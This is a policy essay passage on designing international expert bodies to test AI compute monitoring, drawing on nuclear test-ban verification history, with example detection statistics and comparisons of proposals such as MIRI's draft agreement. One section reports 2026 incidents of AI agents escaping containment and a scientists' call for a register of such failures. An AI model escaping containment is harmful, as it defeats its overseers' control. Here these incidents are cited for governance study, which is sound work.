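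1. **Agree on the claim.** The participants choose to test whether monitors can tell that a small cluster did no undeclared training. They write a threat model and decide which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that any compute limit has to specify this, along with whether it applies to total computing or to speed.
2. **Prepare the work.** A host team runs the cluster for 200 separate days. On 160 days it does only what it has declared, including simulations that might look like training. On the other 40 it also runs an undeclared training job. The team deposits a sealed list of the 40 days.
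3. **Analyse the records blind.** Four national teams receive the declarations and the meter readings, but not the list. Working separately, they mark the days they find suspicious and note how soon they could have raised the alarm.
4. **Look for leaks.** Another team plays the spy. It uses the same readings to guess which of four kinds of lawful work the cluster was doing.
5. **Open the list.** The participants score the teams, publish the error rates and decide what to change before the next round.

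Suppose one national team finds 34 of the 40 undeclared jobs and raises eight false alarms on the 160 honest days. Its detection rate is 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 71 to 93 percent. Its false-alarm rate is 5 percent, with an interval of about 3 to 10 percent.

This would be a respectable start but not good enough for a treaty. If monitors checked 100 data centres on one day a week, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would produce about 260 false alarms a year. A rate of one in 1,000 would produce about five. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher than one in 1,000, the team would have to judge about 3,000 days of honest operation without a single false alarm. A 200-day trial could reveal a bad system, but it would be too short to prove that a good one was ready.

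The team playing the spy would be right 25 percent of the time by guessing. If it were right 40 percent of the time with one day's readings and 70 percent with a month's, the monitoring system would be leaking information, and the leak would grow as records accumulated. The designers could make the readings less detailed and repeat the trial to measure how much detection ability they had lost. Negotiators would have figures for the trade-off between transparency and security, but they would still have to decide how much leakage to accept.

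Comparing the national teams' results with one another would also be useful. Such a comparison exposed the disagreements among the GSE's data centres in 1991. If the American and Chinese teams flagged mostly the same days, their governments would find it harder to blame a later alarm on the other side's methods. If the results differed, the teams could look for the reason while no one was being accused of anything.

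The detection rate would apply only to the kinds of cheating the host team tried, which is the trial's main weakness. A government might withhold its best methods, and a real violator would have more money and time. A small cluster may also be easier to understand than one with tens of thousands of chips. Still, the trial would address the central question from the start, which the GSE's first two trials did not.

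### A body to record containment failures

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in a letter for an international body with a different mandate. It would set standards for *containment*, which means keeping an AI system under test from reaching computers outside the test. It would also keep a register of failures. The letter responded to that year's break-ins by AI agents.

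According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the signatories want developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They think voluntary commitments are not enough. They also say organisations that build or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strict containment standards immediately, without waiting for governments to create the new body.

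Reports of the letter differ on what would go into the register. CNA mentions "significant security incidents", while BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* says developers would have to report every incident in which containment failed. The difference matters because a company that could decide which incidents were significant could leave out the embarrassing ones. Both reports say the records should eventually become public.

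Unlike Daley's group, this body would set rules and collect reports rather than look for hidden training runs. It would need far less access to secret facilities, since a company could describe how an agent escaped without revealing how it had trained the model. But it would depend on companies to report their own failures. Its record of real escapes could also give Daley's testers more realistic threat models.

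Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. The signatories partly agree, blaming some incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

Engineers commonly deal with such failures through standards and incident records, so LeCun's argument is not a strong objection to the proposed body. It is a stronger objection to treating the incidents as signs of a coming catastrophe. One could still object, more modestly, that companies could have prevented some of the break-ins by following existing security practice, and that a new international body would take years to recommend that practice.

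The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters on 9 October that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems. The scientists' letter appeared four days later, so she was not replying to it directly. The act may well be adequate for models that companies offer in Europe, but the scientists want a single worldwide register, and a company that tests an unreleased model outside Europe may have nothing to report to the EU.

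Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested going further than the scientists, with an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and collect incident reports. That would give the board power over when companies could sell their products. The American government is unlikely to accept this because it opposes global rules.

### The technical body in MIRI's draft agreement

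Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects artificial superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A Coalition Technical Body would administer the agreement, with divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use, controlling research and reviewing technical questions.

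The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one-hundredth of the limit in the earlier example of a hidden run. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times the draft's limit. Before starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from inspectors representing both the United States and China. The technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

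Monitoring at this level would be far more demanding than under Daley's agreement. States would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared facilities, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days.

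The low limits follow from the agreement's aim. Daley wants governments to be warned of a rival's largest training runs and can tolerate missing some smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think that a single success by anyone could be fatal. They also estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, so they would restrict research on algorithms too. The technical body would keep a list of permitted training methods, which would make its experts responsible for policing other scientists' work.

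The Group of Scientific Experts could only make recommendations, and it needed consensus to do so. By contrast, the director-general of the proposed technical body could lower a compute limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This is a practical way to keep limits from going out of date while diplomats negotiate.

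The United States and China would still keep control. They would initially be the council's only members, with the power to appoint and dismiss the director-general, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The council would also have to approve challenge inspections of suspicious sites by consensus. Read on its own, the article containing this rule would let either government block an inspection on its own territory. Each government would also continue to collect its own intelligence, which Scher and colleagues want the agreement to support.

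They concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist and propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Joint trials would fit well in that early stage, because the technical body would have trouble defending an order to stop a training run if nobody knew how often its readings were wrong.

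## Membership, mandate and the role of states compared

A network of scientists can assess the science, test methods, collect data or judge compliance. The table lists which of these jobs each of ten bodies and projects did, who controlled the work and what came of it.

| Case | Job | Who chose the experts | Whose data | Who judged the result | Time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
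| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Assess science, design a method | Governments | Existing seismic records | Governments | Seven weeks | Treaty talks, but no ban on underground tests |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Test methods | Governments | National seismic stations | Governments | 20 years | Seismic network of the 1996 treaty |
| Soviet-American stations, 1986 | Test methods, collect data | An American non-profit and the Soviet Academy | Their own stations | The scientists | Six weeks to the first station | Soviet offer to exchange waveforms; testing resumed |
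| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Test methods | Two governments | Measurements at each other's test sites | The two governments | 11 months to the first explosion | Binding protocol in 1990 |
| Test-ban organisation | Collect data | The organisation hires its staff | Stations owned by host states | Each government | Since 1996 | Working network; treaty not in force |
| IAEA | Collect data, judge compliance | The agency hires its inspectors | State declarations and inspections | Agency staff, then a board of 35 states | Since 1957 | Yearly findings; wider powers after Iraq |
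| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Assess science | Organisers | None of their own | The signatories | Since 2023 | Joint statements |
| International AI Safety Report | Assess science | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | Published research | The writers | Since 2023 | Two full editions |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assess science | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Published research | The members | Four months to a preliminary report | Full report due in 2027 |
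| AI safety institutes' network | Test methods | Each institute | Joint tests | The institutes | Three tests in nine months | Advice for evaluators |

Ten cases are too few for statistical analysis, and the table leaves out networks that nobody managed to set up. Among them, only the IAEA has staff who judge compliance. The projects that produced measurements most quickly, in 1986 and 1988, took place at known test sites with the host government's support. None of the AI bodies has yet tried to detect something a participant was hiding.

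### Who the experts answer to

Governments appointed the members of the GSE, whereas the members of the UN's AI panel serve as individuals. A government that appoints an expert may also send money and equipment. In *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, Dahlman (2013), who had chaired the GSE for 13 years, thought that its link to the official disarmament conference had made it easier for states to commit experts and to invest in stations and tests. Between meetings, hundreds of people built and ran the system in their own countries.

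The think tank BASIC (2013) warned that an expert group might achieve less the more closely governments were involved. It said that government expert groups had tended towards the lowest common denominator, and that experts might come mainly to repeat official positions.

Both accounts can be right, because GSE members had instruments to run between meetings and results to explain at the next one. The UN's group on autonomous weapons has no such work. According to SIPRI, it met for ten days in 2025 and organised its sessions around a draft text. Government control probably does the most harm when experts produce only text.

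Governments can also nominate experts who then serve in a personal capacity. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Secretary-General used this arrangement for a group on verifying nuclear disarmament, inviting 25 governments, including those of China, Russia and the United States, to nominate an expert each. A government has some reason to take the results seriously if it nominated one of the experts, and the expert still has some freedom to disagree with that government. Experts from government laboratories may not feel very free to do so, though.

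For AI monitoring trials, governments could nominate people from institutions that can run the equipment, and independent scientists could check the analysis. Continuity also matters. Dahlman attributes the GSE's steady progress partly to its having only two chairmen in 20 years, whereas international bodies normally rotate the post. All the current terms on the UN's AI panel end on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, who works for the UN in Washington. A testing group that replaced everyone at once would lose much of what it had learned about its equipment.

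### Two powers, a few or everyone

The simplest group would contain only the United States and China. It could start without a UN vote, and fewer people would learn secret information. Daley imagines an agreement between only these two, but says a real one would need the cooperation of other states that host chips, cloud services or parts of a training run. Those states might resist methods they had no part in developing.

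Similarly, poorer countries hurt by the 2008 financial crisis had little influence on the rules that followed, as Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for Chatham House.

VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) argues for opening a group to every state. VERTIC, a London non-profit, consulted 33 researchers, diplomats and policymakers in Vienna and Pretoria about a successor to the GSE. They wanted the group to have a mandate from the UN General Assembly, so that all states would feel it was theirs. They also wanted it to include experts from countries with and without nuclear weapons, and to train people.

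Openness makes the agenda longer. When the General Assembly appointed the AI panel, China asked that capacity-building be treated as a "core issue" and Iran asked that developing countries be heard, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Both requests are reasonable, but meeting them would not show whether a power meter can reveal a hidden training run.

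Some arrangements fall between restricted and open membership. The GSE accepted experts from invited states, and the Conference on Disarmament (1995) admitted invited non-members to the test-ban talks. For biological weapons, governments have considered an advisory system in which a body open to all states gathers information and a smaller one examines it. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, tried this out with an open online session and then a meeting in Trieste of 38 participants from 32 countries.

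An AI group could be organised similarly. The United States, China and a few states with chips or testing skills would run the trials, while a larger forum suggested claims to test and discussed the results. Other states could join the trials by contributing a team or a computing cluster. Access to data can be a reason to join. The CTBTO, for example, shares its monitoring data only with states that have signed the treaty. But a group that admitted only contributors would exclude countries with no trained staff, so it would need to pay for some training.

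### Whether middle powers can lead

Sweden proposed the GSE and provided both chairmen, and Norway provided the scientific secretary. But the United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the conference that created the group, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Conference on Disarmament*. Norway later led a UN group on disarmament verification whose 25 members included all five permanent members of the Security Council (Norwegian government's *Norway to chair UN expert group on nuclear disarmament verification*).

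Middle powers have less success when the great powers do not join. In February 2026 about a third of the countries at a summit on military AI agreed to a declaration, but the United States and China did not, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported. The signatories can follow the declaration, but they cannot bind the two countries that matter most to it.

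Middle powers also depend more on others in AI than Sweden did in seismology. Swedish stations could record a Soviet explosion without Soviet permission, but Singapore cannot test an unreleased American model unless its developer agrees. Wilkinson and colleagues add that middle powers have become less willing to pursue strict rules because they are anxious about access to frontier technology.

A trial of monitoring equipment requires a computing cluster, people who will try to deceive the monitors, and a host that both sides trust, but not a frontier model. Singapore would be a plausible place to start because it has led joint tests by the AI safety institutes and hosted American and Chinese researchers. American export rules might still limit what Chinese participants could do with the chips.

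### Consensus and the limits of the mandate

The main argument for consensus is that rivals are more likely to join a group that cannot outvote them. The drawback is that one member can block the rest. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls by consensus. Russia has faced accusations of undermining the arrangement by blocking updates to the control lists.

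The talks on autonomous weapons have been slow too. Informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 led to a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2025 the group was still discussing a draft, and its mandate required consensus. The UN's group on disarmament verification adopted its report by consensus (Norwegian government's *GGE to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues*), but the report did not oblige any state to disarm.

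A testing group could require consensus for its recommendations but not for its measurements. If a monitoring system missed 6 of 40 hidden training jobs, members would publish that result even if one government disliked it. The GSE partly did this by putting national research in appendices that the whole group did not have to endorse. Governments may refuse to host a test whose results they cannot suppress, so the participants would have to agree on publication before anyone knew the outcome.

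The mandate should probably exclude judging compliance, at least at first. Experts who had just accused China of cheating would struggle to run their next trial with Chinese engineers. They would also be basing their accusations on methods with unknown error rates. But this would leave nobody to settle ambiguous cases, as with the suspected Chinese nuclear test of 2020.

A group can measure how well monitoring identifies violations without judging compliance itself. The GSE put off this measurement for 15 years. An AI group's mandate should therefore require it to publish detection and false-alarm rates, and leave governments to decide whether those rates are adequate.

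The tasks should be precise, but the political purpose can stay rather vague. The people VERTIC consulted wanted clear technical limits on the work, but they also wanted states to be able to justify it in terms of their own foreign policies. An American official could present an AI trial as a security measure while a Chinese official presented it as scientific cooperation. That would do little harm as long as both had agreed what to measure.

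### Companies as members, witnesses and test subjects

Nuclear monitoring offers little guidance on how to treat the companies that dominate AI, because governments owned the bombs and the test sites. Wilkinson and colleagues write that public agencies can't hire enough technical staff or force companies to disclose everything the agencies need to know, so they rely on companies to report on themselves or grant access voluntarily. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI safety institute in 2023, which they say is less than a major AI company spends in a week.

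The nearest parallel may be the chemical industry's part in the work of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). But Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. Chemical inspectors can check whether a banned substance is present, whereas AI inspectors may have to decide whether an ability is dangerous, which is harder to do without help from the people who built the model.

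Those people do not all have the same interests. A chip maker might favour monitoring that requires customers to buy new chips, while a cloud company might prefer monitoring based on reports it already compiles. A developer with its own data centres might like a rule that applies only to rented ones. A group that invited "industry" to send one representative would hear only some of these views.

Company scientists could help design the tests if they were members. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms-control research on military AI, because existing diplomacy and verification are not ready for it. A few companies hold much of the practical experience of training frontier models. An engineer from one of them could quickly spot a test that would be easy to cheat. But the same engineer might steer the group away from methods that would be expensive for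 the company, or learn something useful about a competitor.

Members from companies should therefore publish their employment, research funding and shareholdings. Shares matter as much as a salary, and an employee on leave may still own them. These members should withdraw from discussions of their employer or a direct competitor, and should not vote on whether a method is good enough to recommend. A testing group could also follow the Oxford proposal for a UN panel and admit a few industry staff to its working groups but none to its main committee.

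**As witnesses**, company scientists would share what they know without making decisions. An OPCW temporary working group on AI used outside speakers extensively, and its members called the speakers' technical, scientific and policy perspectives "the primary foundation for the recommendations" (OPCW, 2026). Hearing from witnesses is an efficient way to learn about a fast-moving subject, but witnesses choose what to leave out, and a group with no data of its own may not notice the omissions.

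The rules for witnesses can be lighter. The group should say who each witness works for, publish their evidence or a summary of it, and put the same questions to competitors and critics. It should also ask for the records behind important claims. Companies could correct factual errors about their own systems, as they can for the International AI Safety Report, but they could not rewrite the conclusions.

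The rules need to be strictest when companies are the **subjects of testing** and supply a model or a computing cluster. Company staff may have to operate the equipment, but they should not set the pass mark, score the results or see which days contain hidden training jobs. Companies could ask the group to remove trade secrets before publication, within a fixed time, and someone neutral would settle disputes. The testers should own no shares in the company or its competitors and agree not to take a job there for a period afterwards. If the company contributes to the cost, the money should go through a common fund.

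A company could gain too much influence by combining the roles. Suppose an engineer at a cloud company helps the group decide which kinds of cheating to test for, a colleague testifies that the company's logs are reliable, and the company supplies the cluster the group uses to test them. Each contribution might be useful, but together they would let the company shape its own examination. The safest rule is that no company may have more than one role in the same trial. Because there are so few companies at the frontier, the group would sometimes have to rely on academics and former employees instead.

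Unofficial talks can be more relaxed about membership because they decide nothing. The American think tank CNAS (2024) describes a dialogue on testing military AI whose American, Chinese and other participants included people with corporate, military and intelligence backgrounds. For talks like these, disclosing participants' affiliations would probably be enough.

### What states supply and how they can misuse it

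Companies can leave a voluntary trial whenever it becomes inconvenient, but a government can pass a law requiring them to keep records and admit foreign testers. Governments also control access to military and intelligence facilities, and only they can give the group an official mandate or impose consequences on a country that cheats. Daley suggests these could include closer inspections or suspending reciprocal market access.

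States are also the most dependable source of money. The text of the test-ban treaty reproduced by the Alva Myrdal Centre divides the organisation's costs among its members according to the UN's scale of assessments. Donations may be quicker to arrange, but they leave a group open to suspicion about its donors, as the UN's AI panel has found.

A state can misuse its position by delaying the work. In the 1970s the Soviet government wanted a full seismic trial to wait for a treaty. Rules with a harmless purpose can also cause delay. BASIC describes a UN expert group on banning the production of nuclear bomb material that would have ended if the disarmament conference had agreed to start negotiating. This rule was supposed to reassure states that the group would not undermine the conference, but it could have stopped the technical work when negotiators needed it. The GSE, by contrast, reported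 directly to the test-ban negotiators.

*Selective nomination* is harder to prevent. A government can send a scientist who agrees with it, or block another country's candidate. In 1995, Western states disputed who should chair a working group in the test-ban talks, and France vetoed Australia's candidacy, according to the Acronym Institute. Such a veto may be only a nuisance, but biased analysts could spoil a trial. Blind analysis would make it harder for them to do so.

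Governments can also misuse experts after the work is finished. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues for scientist-led cooperation but warns that policymakers can co-opt or blame "independent" experts, or reframe their findings. Publishing the data would make a false summary easier to expose but would not stop such misuse.

The damage done by a state's withdrawal depends on what it withdraws. Russia revoked its ratification of the test-ban treaty but still sends data from its stations. In September 2026, a request from the American government to two companies interrupted British testing of new models, without any change to a treaty. An AI group could protect itself a little by keeping copies of its code, equipment and results in several countries, but it could not replace access to a departing country's data centres.

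### Do governments need a crisis first?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that better summits and clearer principles will not end the deadlock over AI. The United States and China each want an advantage, and the companies have commercial reasons to resist costly rules. A serious accident could change this by making inaction worse for them than cooperation. It would weaken the usual vetoes and force leaders to decide quickly, but the opportunity would soon pass. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the response to work best if institutions, technical experts and monitoring equipment are already in place.

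The main example is the 2008 financial crisis, when central banks and finance ministries could act at once and governments strengthened existing international bodies. The contrasting example is WannaCry, malicious software that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in 2017. Britain improved its arrangements for responding to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority or a prepared procedure to respond.

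The COVID-19 pandemic complicates the argument for preparation, which evidently helps only if governments choose to use it. The World Health Organization already existed and declared an emergency in January 2020, but governments mostly acted on their own.

These cases are better evidence for preparing for a crisis than for the claim that only a crisis will bring agreement. All three of the paper's detailed case studies are crises, so they cannot show how often governments reach agreements without one. The nuclear record is mixed. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to stronger IAEA inspections, though the model protocol took another six years. The test ban, however, followed the end of the Cold War rather than a nuclear accident.

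The AI break-ins of 2026 led to calls for international oversight and may have made the American–Chinese incident channel easier to agree on, but Trump still opposed global rules that November. The incidents were perhaps too small, and they lacked two features that Wilkinson and colleagues think helped in the 2008 financial crisis, when all the major economies suffered together and experts understood how the crisis was spreading. An AI accident might hurt one country and leave its rival ahead, and the two might disagree about whether a system had malfunctioned or someone had ordered an attack.

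Experts who had already analysed computing records together would be useful in that situation. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend giving AI safety institutes formal crisis-response powers and setting up direct contacts between experts in different countries. But frightened leaders might adopt whichever monitoring system was available. If only its manufacturer had tested it, their treaty could rely on a system with an unknown error rate.

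### Three possible designs

A **state-mandated technical group** has the best record, since the GSE and the official experiment of 1988 both contributed to binding agreements. Its great weakness is that it takes a long time to set up. The GSE got its mandate three years after the unproductive meeting of 1973 and held its first large trial eight years after that. VERTIC hoped in 2017 that a similar group on nuclear disarmament could begin work in the early 2020s, but in 2024 Brazil and Norway were still collecting views for a resolution to create one, according to VCDNP.

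An AI version of the nuclear monitoring group might start sooner under the American–Chinese dialogue than under the UN, since the United States opposed the UN's scientific panel. The two governments could invite a few other countries to supply equipment and independent analysts. But the group would depend heavily on relations between the two countries' leaders, and a dispute over trade or Taiwan could stop an unrelated trial.

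A network of AI safety institutes already exists and has completed several joint tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty that would give such a network much more power. Institutes would oversee audits of models trained above a compute threshold and of their developers' security and management. They could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

The evidence does not yet justify giving the network the power to stop work. Its first test showed how easily differences in software can distort a score. Britain's own institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, as the proposal acknowledges. The power to stop work would also make it harder to bring in China. For now, the network is better suited to improving methods and training people who could later join a wider group.

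An **independent scientists' body** could begin fastest, as the seismologists did in 1986. Dahlman has proposed an open international network of scientists to support nuclear disarmament, drawing partly on a project that the test-ban organisation launched in 2008. That project presented more than 200 studies at a conference of over 600 people from 100 countries. Only a few of the studies were done solely for the test ban, so the project mostly collected research already under way.

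An open network is an inexpensive way to find useful ideas, but nobody in it has to do the dull tests that a monitoring system also needs. Dahlman concluded that complex problems such as verification required a lasting framework and someone to coordinate the work, and that occasional meetings and publications were not enough. Independent AI scientists could write test procedures, run trials on rented chips and check other groups' statistics, but they could not get into a military data centre.

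The state-mandated group is therefore the best design for trials that need access to both countries' facilities, but scientists and institutes need not wait for it. They could run early trials on their own equipment and publish the code, the assumptions about cheating and the error rates in a form that an official group could adopt. However, governments might not trust results they had not commissioned. For example, two years after scientists put seismometers in Kazakhstan, the American government still insisted on testing its own method at the Soviet site.
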